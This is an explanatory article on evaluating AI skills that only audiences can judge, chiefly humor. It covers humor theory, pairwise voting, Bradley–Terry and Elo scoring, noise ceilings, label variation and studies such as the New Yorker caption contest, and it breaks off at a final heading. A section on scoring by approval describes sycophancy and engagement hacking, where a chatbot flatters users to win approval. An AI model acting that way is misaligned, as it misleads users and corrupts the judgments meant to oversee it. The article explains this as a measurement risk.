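# Evaluating AI skills that only an audience can judge, such as humor and cultural timing

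## What it means to test a skill that only an audience can judge

Researchers measure most abilities of AI systems by comparing a system's answers with answers fixed in advance. An arithmetic benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) comes with such answers, called the ground truth, which are the same no matter who does the marking. Humor, storytelling and the timing of a post have no ground truth. They are audience-judged skills, meaning that a group's response determines whether they succeed. A joke, for example, succeeds when some group of people finds it funny. Language models now write jokes, stories and posts, and evaluating how well they do it requires measuring people's reactions.

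The philosopher Ted Cohen told a joke about a panhandler outside a theater. A passerby refuses to give him money, quotes "Neither a borrower nor a lender be" and credits Shakespeare. The panhandler answers with a two-word obscenity and credits David Mamet. People who know how much the characters in Mamet's plays swear tend to laugh, while anyone else just hears a man swearing. First Things' *Pure Jokes* quotes Cohen's conclusion that every joke is "conditional", meaning that it works only for listeners who bring something to it, even if that is just the language. Some jokes require knowledge, as this one does, and others require an attitude, a distinction Metapsychology describes in its account of Cohen's book. An answer key that labeled the joke either "funny" or "not funny" would therefore be wrong for some listeners.

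People with different attitudes can also disagree about what is funny. In *Benign Violations* (2010), McGraw and Warren gave students a short text about a church that raffles off a Hummer, a large SUV, to attract members. It amused 92% of the readers who never went to church and 62% of the churchgoers. When a credit union held the raffle instead, the two groups did not differ reliably. Only 39 students read the church version, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

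Most scholars have traced humor to incongruity, a clash between what a listener expects and what arrives. In an example from DW's *Laughter in the Lab* (2002), two fish are in a tank, and one asks the other how to drive it. But in *Differentiating What Is Humorous From What Is Not*, Warren and McGraw (2016) object that scholars have defined incongruity in at least four ways, none of which separates funny things from unfunny ones. Accidentally killing a loved one, for example, is incongruous but not funny. The benign violation theory improves on this explanation by proposing that people are amused when they see something as both wrong or threatening and harmless. It can seem harmless because another norm permits it, because the listener cares little about the norm it breaks (as with the church raffle), or because it feels distant.

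This theory cannot serve as an answer key either. The listener judges what is "wrong" and what is "harmless," so applying the theory to a joke requires knowing the listener first.

### A sum, an experiment and a joke

The product of 17 and 24 is 408. Anyone can check that at once, and a vote would add nothing.

The choice of a scientific experiment is harder to grade because nobody knows the result in advance, but a test can wait for it. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, and a separate coding agent, the same for every contestant, ran them. The score depends on the quality of the resulting submission and the computing time it took, not on anyone's opinion of the experimental plans. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task, with a 95% interval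 from 1.15 to 4.37.

In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), research agents proposed and ranked 415 small experiments, and a separate program then attempted all of them, including those ranked last. This precaution is useful because running only the favorites would not reveal what the other experiments would have shown. The agents' first choices matched the most valuable experiment more often than random picks did, but Kanke could not show that they did better than taking the experiment the agent had written down first. The test still relies on opinion at the end, because three model auditors judged how valuable each result was.

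Sometimes results are years away, and evaluators have to rely on opinion instead. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals, then scored models by how often they preferred the same proposal in a pair as the researchers did. On the final 92 pairs, other researchers agree with the chosen answer an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time. The experts could all be wrong about a proposal, and running the study might reveal it. Some of their disagreements were simply errors, such as when one person had misread the text. Letting researchers talk in pairs, and then keeping only their high-confidence preferences, raised agreement from 53% to 68%.

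A joke "only has viability if the audience thinks it's funny" (Gini, 2019). If a room full of people was amused, no later discovery will show that they weren't. Two people can disagree about a joke even though both understood it perfectly, and if they agree after discussing it, one of them may only be being polite. Some philosophers would object that "funny" means a joke deserves amusement, whether or not it gets any, so people can be wrong to laugh. A tester can partly allow for this by asking people again once they have had time to think, but that still relies on the audience's judgment.

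### Explaining, predicting and writing

Explaining a joke, predicting which joke an audience will prefer, and writing one that it prefers are separate abilities, but people often treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

Explaining a joke comes closest to having an answer key. An explanation of the fish joke is incomplete if it leaves out the armored vehicle, whoever reads it. In *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) prepared written explanations for 600 jokes, from simple puns to topical jokes that depend on knowing the news, and used them to assess explanations by eight language models. One of the researchers scored all 4,800 model explanations from 0 to 5 for accuracy and again for completeness. When two outsiders re-scored a sample, more than four in five of the scores were within a point of each other. None of the models could reliably explain every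 type of joke. They were from the generation of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has long been superseded, so the method is now more interesting than the result. The same researchers' survey, *Who's Laughing Now?* (2025), treats explaining and creating humor as separate tasks.

A person could explain jokes well and still be unable to predict which one an audience would prefer. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, tested prediction directly. They showed a language model pairs of jokes, asked which was better, and compared its answers with the choices people had made. Across three collections of jokes, it matched the human choice 41%, 32% and 37% of the time, while random guessing would get 50%. They then trained a small statistical model on people's past choices, describing each pair of jokes by 17 features such as wordplay and dark humor. This model reached 83%, 64% and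 77% on the same collections, but much of what it learned did not carry over from one collection to another. The version trained on votes from the discussion site Reddit scored 52% and 51% on the other two collections, barely better than guessing.

The same project entered a joke-writing contest with human judges. Its system wrote 50 candidate jokes for each assignment and used the trained predictor to pick one. It came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. The ranking measures writing and choosing together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. But the system won while a language model in the same project picked jokes badly when asked outright, which is a good reason not to infer one ability from another.

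### Reliability, construct validity and audience

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement would come out the same if someone repeated it, for instance with different judges from the same population. Individual judges can disagree almost completely while their average stays steady. In *TasteBench*, a benchmark for predicting how foods taste, agreement among the human tasters was only 0.077, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But the reliability of the panel's combined rankings, estimated by splitting the panel in half and comparing the halves, was 0.825. Each rating mixes something the tasters share with something personal, and the personal parts tend to cancel in an average, so that quadrupling the panel halves what remains of them.

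Disagreement also limits how well any predictor can do, which researchers call the noise ceiling. The best model on *TasteBench* picked the preferred item of a pair 66.1% of the time, compared with 65.0% for the median human taster.

A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is named after. Reddit vote counts don't measure funniness alone because, as Tikhonov and Ivanov point out, they depend partly on how many people saw a post and when. They also cite a 2023 study in which over 90% of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT repeated the same 25. If a test showed each judge a single joke, a system that had memorized one good joke would do very well even if it couldn't write new ones.

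The choice of audience, the people whose response counts as success, matters a great deal for jokes. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, compared how far people share preferences about faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. The average rating from other people correlated at 0.59 with an individual's ratings of how attractive faces were. For jokes, with 11,067 raters, the correlation was 0.34, the lowest of all the datasets. Higashi's results give little support to the idea that people split into two camps with opposite tastes in jokes, though they don't rule it out. When Higashi let the model give some people preferences that ran against the majority's, its predictions for jokes barely improved.

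Age and sex account for some of the differences in how people judge humor. In more than 120,000 ratings, *Don't Take it Personally* (2022) found that groups were equally good at recognizing that a text was a joke, but differed in how funny they found it and how often they failed to get it. The oldest group failed to get the joke most often.

Time changes the audience as well. Nautilus describes a Sumerian tablet, about 4,000 years old, on which a dog walks into a bar, says it can't see a thing and decides to open "this one". Scholars can translate the words, but nobody can say with confidence whether or why they were funny. Shorter periods matter too. Comedians say that comedy is tragedy plus time, and the benign violation theory suggests this is because a disaster needs distance before it seems harmless. By the same reasoning, a small mishap should get less funny with time, because it soon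 stops feeling wrong.

The claim that a joke is funny is incomplete unless it specifies who finds it funny and when. Developers sometimes do specify the audience for this kind of claim. When Anthropic described its Opus 4.7 model as more "tasteful", a spokesperson told Axios that the company meant work closer to what an experienced practitioner in the field would consider great (*AI's taste test*, 2026). Experienced practitioners are a much narrower audience than the general public.

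### Two positions on what replaces the answer key

One position is that there is no truth about quality beyond a large enough sample of reactions. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues presented a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and they called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". The site's operator, LMArena, grants that preferences are "subjective, diverse, and complex" and treats this as a reason to gather votes from more people. The argument is especially strong for jokes, because if a joke's success consists in the audience's response, counting responses measures success directly. Tikhonov and Ivanov hold a more careful version, in which each human label is a sample from a distribution of preferences. A 60–40 split then describes the audience, and there is no need to decide that the minority is wrong.

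LaughLab, an online experiment that the psychologist Richard Wiseman ran in 2001 and 2002, collected votes on jokes from more than 100,000 people in 70 countries, according to DW. CBS News' *The World's Funniest Joke* put the final tally at about two million votes on 40,000 jokes. In the winning joke, a hunter's friend collapses, an emergency operator tells the hunter to make sure the friend is dead, and the hunter shoots him. Many other jokes had scored higher with particular groups, Wiseman said in Lawrence Journal-World's *Worldwide joke hunt yields winner*, but this one had "real universal appeal". The vote had found the joke with the broadest acceptance, which need not be anyone's favorite. Radiolab's *A Joke's a Joke the World Around?* (2010) called the results extremely skewed, since they covered only people willing and able to fill out joke surveys online. Collecting more votes from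 the same sort of people would not have corrected that skew.

The rival position is that cultural output has meaning only in context, and that evaluators must judge it there. Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) take this position in *Computational hermeneutics*, drawing on hermeneutics, the study of interpretation in the humanities. *Huckleberry Finn* reads differently today than it did to a nineteenth-century American, and several readings of a work can be valid even when they conflict. They compare marking such work right or wrong to asking whether *Anna Karenina* is a better novel than *Jane Eyre*. People can answer that question, but their answers rest on assumptions they brought with them. They want benchmarks to run over several exchanges instead of one, involve people as well as machines, and measure the cultural context along with the output. In their view, "thin signals of like/dislike"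 cannot supply that context, and no single suite of tests could settle which model is best at culture.

The essay by Kommers and colleagues makes an argument and reports no experiment. It also doesn't explain how a company with one chatbot should decide what the chatbot will do when two groups of users disagree and both readings are valid. In practice, the two positions are closer than they sound. Kommers and colleagues approve of a dataset that sorts human feedback by the raters' demographic group, which is still a collection of reactions with better labels. Recording who voted, when, and what they were looking at removes much of the objection to counting votes, though the record still doesn't show why people liked something.

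### The danger of scoring by approval

It matters why an audience approves of an output, because an output can win approval without being good. Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of the truth or their interests. A related fault is engagement hacking, which means increasing user activity, such as clicks, shares, replies or return visits, in ways that don't make the output better by the audience's own considered judgment.

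When answers make factual claims, a checker can find votes that went to a wrong one. Surge AI, a company with a commercial interest in rival forms of evaluation, reviewed 500 votes from LMArena and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches, and the rectangular one has 117. The software engineer Sean Goedecke suggests that a person comparing answers outside a real task can be swayed by polish, while a person trying to fix broken code soon finds out which answer works. Training a model on the votes pushes it toward whatever won them, including polish.

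A joke's quality can't be measured like a physical object, so a test of humor has to rely on the audience's judgment, which flattery can bias. If a chatbot gets laughs by telling users how witty they are, the laughter is real, but the only people who can judge the jokes are the users it just flattered.

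## How ratings and votes become scores

A tester can ask people to rate each joke, say from 1 to 5, or show them two jokes and ask which is funnier, a method called pairwise comparison. Either way, turning thousands of answers into a few scores requires assumptions about the audience that aren't visible in the final scores.

### Rating scales and pairwise comparison

To rate a joke, a judge has to decide what the numbers mean. Some people save 5 for jokes that make them laugh out loud, while others give a 3 to anything harmless. Suppose Ann rates two jokes 2 and 3, and Ben rates the same jokes 4 and 5. They agree about which is funnier. But if Ann sees only the better joke and Ben only the worse one, the worse joke scores higher, 4 to 3. Asking judges to compare two jokes avoids this problem, because strict and lenient judges can both say which they prefer.

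Pairwise comparison doesn't remove every disagreement. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people rated how well captions fit images, and the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.654. The paper attributes the variation to how people used the scale. But correlation ignores differences in strictness. If one person rated every caption a point lower than another did, their ratings would still correlate perfectly. Much of the disagreement may therefore have been about the captions, and pairwise comparison would not have removed that part.

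Comparing items is usually faster than rating them. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments, each with 100 online workers randomly assigned to score items or compare them in pairs. With product taglines, the median worker took 251 seconds to compare and 342 to score, though comparing also required only one answer per pair. The comparisons disagreed with one another 29% of the time, and scores converted into comparisons disagreed 31% of the time, so the gain in consistency may be small for matters of taste. The advantage was much larger for a factual task, estimating distances between cities, where comparing produced 17% errors and scoring 46%.

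Each comparison yields only a single choice, so a tester needs more of them. Comparisons also don't measure absolute quality, since one joke wins even when both are terrible.

### From votes to strengths

The Bradley–Terry model turns many pairwise choices into one strength score per competitor. Ernst Zermelo worked it out for chess in the 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects many derivations, the simplest of which starts from odds.

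Suppose joke A beats joke B in two out of three votes (odds of 2 to 1), and B beats joke C in three out of four (3 to 1). The model assumes that odds multiply along a chain, so A should beat C at odds of 6 to 1, or in 86% of votes.

One way to see why is to compare A with C only through B. A wins if A beats B and B beats C, which has a probability of 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. C wins if both votes go the other way, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. Other results don't count. The ratio of 1/2 to 1/12 is again 6 to 1.

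Now pick any joke as a reference, and let s_A be the odds that A beats it. The odds that the reference beats B are 1/s_B. Multiplying along the chain gives odds of s_A/s_B that A beats B. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so:

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A joke with a strength of 3 should therefore beat a joke with a strength of 2 in three votes out of five.

The Elo scale, which Arpad Elo developed for chess, expresses the same relationship in points. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a competitor with rating R has a strength of 10^(R/400). Substituting this into the formula, and writing d for A's rating minus B's, gives:

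P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a gap of 41 points, the higher-rated competitor should win about 56% of the votes, because 10^(−41/400) is about 0.79 and 1/1.79 is about 0.56. With a gap of 100 points, the example in *GenAI Arena* (2024), it should win 64%. These predictions depend only on the gaps, so adding 1,000 points to every rating wouldn't change them. A rating of 1,200 therefore doesn't show that anyone found the competitor funny.

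Chess organizations update a player's rating after each game. If a leaderboard did this with votes, the final ratings would depend on the order of the votes, as *GenAI Arena* explains. Leaderboards therefore often fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once, choosing the competitor strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. At the best fit, each competitor's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A joke that won every vote would have no finite strength, because a higher value would always fit better.

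The basic model does not allow for ties. *SciArena* (2025), a voting site for answers to scientific questions, counts every vote twice and splits each tie into one win per side. It then refits the model to 100 random resamples of the votes to see how much the ratings vary. This treatment of ties is reasonable, but it loses the difference between indifference and disagreement, which is relevant to humor. Two people who shrug at both jokes in a pair affect the ratings exactly as much as two people who each love a different one.

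### How many votes a comparison needs

If two joke writers are equally good, each should win half the votes in the long run, but either could win 55% of a small sample by luck. The number of votes needed to rule this out depends on the chosen significance level and power. The significance level is the risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and researchers usually set it at 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference, and a common target is 80%.

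The formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, combines these choices with the two win rates. For a true rate of 55% tested against 50%, it gives:

N = [(1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of votes needed.

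| True win rate | Gap in Elo points | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 17 | about 3,140 |
| 55% | 35 | about 780 |
| 60% | 70 | about 190 |
| 70% | 147 | about 50 |

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, checked how often real comparisons are this close. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, 17.6% had a win rate within ten points of 50%. At 90% power, 26 votes would have been enough to tell the two models in the median pair apart, while a pair with a 55% win rate needs about 1,050. Lee warns that the median figure understates the votes typically needed, because pairs with a clear difference tend to attract more votes.

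These figures assume that every vote is independent. A hundred votes from one person mostly measure that person's taste, and 780 votes on the same ten jokes are weak evidence about the writer's other jokes. Lee also points out that failing to find a difference doesn't show that two systems are equal. A test with 100 votes would usually miss a 55% win rate.

### The noise ceiling

Suppose that for every pair of jokes, 65% of readers prefer one joke to the other. A predictor that always picks the majority's choice will match a randomly chosen reader 65% of the time. No predictor that knows only the jokes can do better, so the noise ceiling is 65%. An ordinary reader who guesses that others share their taste will match a random reader only about 55% of the time (0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35). A model can therefore score higher than the average person without exceeding the ceiling.

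The ceiling also depends on what counts as the correct answer. If it is the majority vote of a five-person panel, the perfect predictor will match it 76% of the time, because a small panel's majority sometimes prefers the joke the public likes less. With a panel of 25, it will match 94% of the time. An accuracy of 65% could therefore be the best possible score on one test and mediocre on another, even with the same jokes and the same public.

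Researchers can easily set the ceiling for models too high. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had professional designers compare AI-generated graphics for a dataset called *TASTE* (unrelated to the collection of AI safety proposals with the same name). They use as their ceiling the rate at which a single designer matches the majority of a five-person panel, which they report as 74.1%. But each designer's own vote counts toward that majority, which raises the rate. Five people tossing coins would score 69% by the same method. The panels split five to none on 17% of pairs, four to one on 36% and three to two on 47%. Based on these splits, a designer matches the majority of the other four about 60% of the time, counting ties as half a match. A small model that the researchers trained on the designers' choices reached 61%, which is well below the published ceiling but about level with a designer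 by the corrected figure.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this problem by splitting the judges into two groups, calculating the ceiling from one group and scoring the model against the other. If the model beats the ceiling by more than chance would explain, the researchers look for a mistake, such as test answers that leaked into the training data, rather than claim superhuman performance.

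Splitting a panel can also show that there was little shared preference to predict. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026), fifteen listeners compared clips of synthetic speech from commercial systems. On pairs with a clear majority, 76% of the listeners sided with it. But when the researchers split each panel into random halves, the majorities of the two halves agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. The 76% figure is higher partly because it excludes the pairs on which listeners were most divided.

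### When one score covers two audiences

The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a single strength, as if all voters shared one taste. Suppose 60% of voters belong to a group that picks joke A over joke B 90% of the time, and the other 40% belong to a group that picks A only 20% of the time. A gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 of the vote, a lead of 85 Elo points. It would have the same lead if every voter leaned mildly toward it, so the score doesn't show that most of the second group, nearly a third of all voters, preferred B.

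Collecting more votes makes the 62% more precise but doesn't reveal the split. The result also depends on whom the tester recruits. If the group sizes were swapped, with 40% of voters in the first group and 60% in the second, A would get 48% and lose, even though nobody had changed their mind.

With more than two competitors, a single score tends to favor jokes that nobody minds. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that with unlimited votes and a separate score for every item, Bradley–Terry ranks items by their Borda count, an old voting rule based on each item's average share of the vote against the others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) had already proved this result for voters who differ in ways the data don't record.

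When a leaderboard ranks competitors by average win rate, their order can depend on which others are included. Suppose 55% of voters rank three jokes in the order daring, mild, weak, and the other 45% rank them mild, weak, daring. The daring joke beats each of the others with 55% of the vote. The mild joke gets 45% against the daring one and 100% against the weak one, an average of 72.5%, so it comes first. If the tester had left out the weak joke, which nobody ranks first, the daring joke would have won.

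Whether the mild joke should win depends on the purpose. A company choosing one greeting for all its customers might want it, while a comedy club probably wouldn't. Halpern and colleagues note the classic criticism that Borda favors bland options over distinctive ones. The same problem affects reward models, which learn from human choices to score outputs and often use the same formula. A chatbot trained to earn high scores from such a model would learn to be mild with everyone.

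Statisticians can fit a separate set of strengths for each hidden group of voters, but *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes these mixture models as notoriously hard to analyze. Recording who voted and reporting each group's result is simpler. Another option is a bridging score, which rewards outputs that appeal to people from groups that are usually opposed. For jokes, though, Higashi found little sign of two opposed camps. If most differences in humor are individual, dividing the audience into a few groups will capture only a small part of them.

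### Cycles and statistical ties

A group can have circular preferences even when every member is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three jokes A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by the same margin, and so does C against A. The Bradley–Terry model would give all three jokes equal strengths and predict a 50–50 split for every pair, although each real split is 67–33. No set of strengths can reproduce the cycle, because strengths always put competitors in a single order. With ten competitors, the model describes 45 pairwise win rates using nine independent numbers.

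In practice, cycles seem to be a modest problem. Zhu and colleagues looked for them in majority votes by five people on four items. Random rankings would produce a cycle 21% of the time. The observed rates were between 6% and 15% for aspects of graphic design, 11% for sushi and 15% for films. The researchers conclude that designers share a weak common order and don't form factions. The low rates support some common order but can't rule out factions. If five designers split into two camps with opposite tastes, one camp has at least three members and wins every vote, so there are no cycles.

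Statistical ties can look like cycles but have a different cause. Suppose systems A, B and C have ratings of 1,040, 1,020 and 1,000, and the test has enough votes to confirm only gaps of 30 points or more. It can separate A from C, but not B from either of them. Nobody's preferences are circular here, and more votes might settle every pair. The organizers of MWAHAHA, the contest that Tikhonov and Ivanov entered, explain in the competition's *Results* that such ties "aren't transitive". They rank each system by how many others are significantly better, so A and B would share first place and C would rank below them, even though B's rating is as close to C's as it is to A's.

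### Treating disagreement as information

Averages and majority votes treat disagreement as noise to remove. Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to measure disagreement about humor in HaHackathon, a competition they describe in *SemEval-2021 Task 7*. They collected 10,000 short texts, mostly tweets, and had 20 Americans judge each one, five from each of four age groups. *Don't Take it Personally* later analyzed these ratings by age and sex. The organizers left out tweets about politics, the pandemic and television characters, because topical jokes become hard to understand once the event has passed.

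The judges first said whether each text was meant to be humorous, whether or not it amused them. They then rated how funny it was, with an option for "I don't get it". On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.736 on whether a text was meant as humor and 0.124 on how funny it was. The organizers treated the first question as having something close to a correct answer, which it does. They replaced 301 of 2,364 batches of answers because the judges had missed obvious jokes, apparently confusing intention with funniness. They had no such grounds for discarding an unusual funniness rating.

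Teams then built systems to predict these judgments, including whether a joke was controversial. The organizers called a joke controversial if its ratings varied more than those of the median joke in the training data. The best system at recognizing humor was right 98% of the time, but the top-ranked team on controversy was right 49% of the time. Five teams had the same scores as a program that answers "controversial" for every joke. A program that never gave that answer would have been right 55% of the time, but the ranking used F1, a measure that gives no credit for correctly calling a joke uncontroversial.

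These results are weak evidence that controversy is unpredictable. The systems are five years old, and the labels were unreliable. Many jokes must have fallen close to the dividing line, where a different set of 20 judges could have changed the label. The organizers also counted "I don't get it" as a rating of 0. A joke that half the judges loved and half didn't understand would count as controversial, even though nobody who understood it disliked it.

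*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) defines human label variation as plausible differences in how people label the same thing. It uses "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the conflicting views can't all be right. According to a study cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), people disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two datasets of preferences between AI answers, and pure error explained less than a quarter of those cases. Major public datasets nevertheless keep only one label per example. Taking a majority vote before training a reward model turns a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split into the same label.

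Some variation in ratings is still error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates differences in what people believe the right label is from inconsistency in how they express that belief. Asking the same people again a week later would help distinguish the two. If one person prefers joke A both times and a friend prefers joke B both times, their tastes probably differ. If each of them changes their answer, the original disagreement may have meant very little.

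A tester can use this information by asking a model to predict the split itself, such as 62–38, and scoring how close it comes. This requires larger panels than most tests have. If the public is evenly divided about a joke, a panel of 20 could easily split anywhere from 6–14 to 14–6, so a model that correctly predicted an even split would often appear wrong.

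## Can models predict what an audience found funny or well written?

A tester can sometimes use records of what earlier audiences chose instead of recruiting a new audience. Magazines, games and discussion sites have such records, some with millions of votes. The tester hides the result, asks a model which joke or story did better, and counts how often the model's answer matches the record. The meaning of a match depends on who voted, what they saw and what question they were answering.

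### The New Yorker caption contest

Every week *The New Yorker* publishes a cartoon without a caption, asks readers to write one, and receives about 6,000 entries. The staff remove offensive and plainly unfunny captions, visitors to a website rate the rest as unfunny (1 point), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3), and the editors pick three finalists. In *Humor in AI*, Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) released 284 million of these ratings, covering 2.2 million captions from 365 contests.

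The average rating was 1.21. Even the ten best captions in a contest averaged only 1.82, so many raters didn't find the crowd's favorites funny. The site shows promising captions more often, both to find the best one quickly and to spare raters the worst. Captions in the top 5% received about 820 ratings each, and those in the bottom half about 85. Extra ratings don't raise an average the way extra views raise a count of upvotes, but a caption that gets a few harsh ratings early has fewer chances to recover.

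The first task in the best-known early benchmark from the contest, *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel and colleagues, 2023), is closer to a test of comprehension than of what people find funny. The task is to pick which of five captions belongs to a cartoon. The best model was right 62% of the time, and people 94%. Each question has a correct answer, whether or not anyone finds the caption funny. For example, a complaint that a single-celled passenger should have bought two seats belongs to the cartoon of a giant amoeba on a plane. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model reached 83% on this task, while the study's 21 non-experts scored 53%. o3 therefore did better than those non-experts but worse than the people in the 2023 study.

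Predicting which of two captions the crowd rated higher tests audience judgment, and it was harder for models. In the standard version, one caption comes from the crowd's top ten and the other from around rank 1,000. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was right 67% of the time and individual crowd workers about 61%. The noise ceiling should be far higher than either score, because each caption has many ratings and the two are far apart in rank.

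Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, raised the score from 67% to 82.4%. They first checked the written descriptions that stood in for the cartoons and found errors in 23.5% of them. One described a snake swallowing a calf as a turtle facing a snake. Correcting the descriptions raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 70% to 73%. Adding explanations of each joke by a stronger model, o1-preview, raised it to 76%, while adding GPT-4o's own explanations lowered it to 71%.

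The largest gain came from fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 cartoons and tested it on 100 others. A humor expert had already judged that more than 85% of o1-preview's explanations captured the joke. So before GPT-4o was fine-tuned on the crowd's choices, it could be given a good explanation of both captions and still pick the one the crowd liked less.

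The same model scored 63.2% on a harder version, which compares captions ranked in the 30s with those ranked in the low 300s. Vural and colleagues also trained a model on contest data. It scored 76% on an easier ranking task, compared with 63% for o3, but only 51% on the harder version, which is no better than guessing.

### Imaginary readers and real experts

A simpler approach would be to tell a model whose taste to imitate. Zhou and colleagues tried nine personas on four models, including a literature student, a female lawyer and Bob Mankoff, the former cartoon editor who created the contest. The lawyer persona did best, raising GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.5% to 76.5% on 200 pairs. That is only six more correct answers, a gain that the best of nine personas could easily show by chance. The Mankoff persona left GPT-4o's score unchanged, and all nine personas made o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI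 model, less accurate.

Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Anamnesis*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash longer personas, with life stories several paragraphs long. Most of the simulated voters chose the crowd's favorite in 29 of 49 contests, compared with 25 when the voters had only a short demographic description. That difference could be chance, but the share of individual simulated votes that went to the favorite also rose, from 52.0% to 59.8%, with a 95% interval for the gain of about 3 to 13 points. Detailed personas may help somewhat, though much less than training on the crowd's choices helped GPT-4o.

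Zhou and colleagues also tested five experts, including Mankoff. Their average accuracy was 78% on the standard version, and Mankoff's was 85.3%, slightly above the trained model. The experts judged only 50 pairs on each version, too few to tell whether the model was better or worse than they were. The researchers also asked them which caption was funnier, not which one the crowd preferred, so some of their "errors" were probably differences in taste.

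Other estimates of expert accuracy vary widely. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a former cartoon editor of the magazine compared the top ten captions as a group with ten from around rank 1,000 and picked the higher-ranked group 94% of the time, while crowd workers did so about 58% of the time. An experienced editor can evidently predict a crowd's average taste better than most of its members can. But Vural and colleagues tested a single expert, who scored 60% on the standard pairs and 40% on the harder ones. They suggest that professionals value originality while crowds prefer jokes that are easy to get.

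That expert also scored 100% on ranking pairs built from the contest's finalists. A perfect score is suspicious on a question of taste. The magazine publishes the finalists, so someone who has followed the contest for years may remember which ones won. Models may have a similar advantage if their training data included old contests.

### Writing captions

Zhang and colleagues also had models write captions, ten for each of 91 cartoons. A judge then compared each set of ten with the crowd's top ten. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, captions by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus won 54% of these comparisons. Human judges preferred Claude's captions less often. Six crowd workers chose them 34% of the time, and the former editor chose them 1.6% of the time.

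The editor found the human captions better phrased and more concise. For a cartoon of aliens at a shopping mall, a version of GPT-4o wrote "We travel light-years, and we still need directions!" The human winner was "Do you think death rays would be considered electronics or sporting goods?"

The comparison is a hard test for the model because each human caption had beaten thousands of rivals, while the model's captions were just its ten attempts. Against captions from the middle of the ranking, GPT-4 Turbo chose Claude's 88% of the time. But GPT-4 Turbo had already rated Claude more highly than people did, and it may have done so here too. Claude 3 Opus is also several generations old, so its win rates are weak evidence of what current models can write.

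### Five models play Cards Against Humanity

In Cards Against Humanity, a party game built on deliberately offensive jokes, players complete the sentence on one card with a phrase from another. For *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) obtained records from an online version in which a player sees one prompt and picks the funniest of ten possible answers. They dropped rounds that took less than 10 seconds or more than two minutes, then sampled 4,947 of the rest. Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played these rounds twice, with the cards reshuffled the second time.

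The five models picked the player's card between 13% and 18% of the time, with Claude doing best. Random picks would match 10% of the time. Always choosing whichever of the ten cards players had picked most often in other rounds matched 19.1% of choices, beating all five models, even though this method ignored the prompt and therefore whether the two cards made a joke together. A statistical model that used the text of both cards reached only 19.8%.

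The rule had an advantage because it drew on 84,110 rounds from other players of the same game, while the models saw no examples. The models also had instructions to pick the funniest card, not the one a player would choose. The result mainly shows how much it helps to know a particular audience, and is weaker evidence that the models didn't understand the jokes.

Any two models chose the same card between 21% and 45% of the time, more often than either model matched the player. Fettach and colleagues suggest that models have partly converged on a sense of humor that differs from people's. Supporting that claim would require knowing how often two players agree, but only one player judged each round, so both that rate and the noise ceiling are unknown.

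The missing figure could change the conclusion. If 25% of players would pick the favorite card in every round and the rest would divide evenly among the other nine, two random players would agree 12.5% of the time, and the best possible predictor would be right 25% of the time. A model that scored 18% would then match a player more often than another player would. If 60% of players would pick the favorite, 18% would be a poor result. Researchers could find out which case is closer to the truth by showing the same ten cards to several dozen players.

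### Position and topic bias

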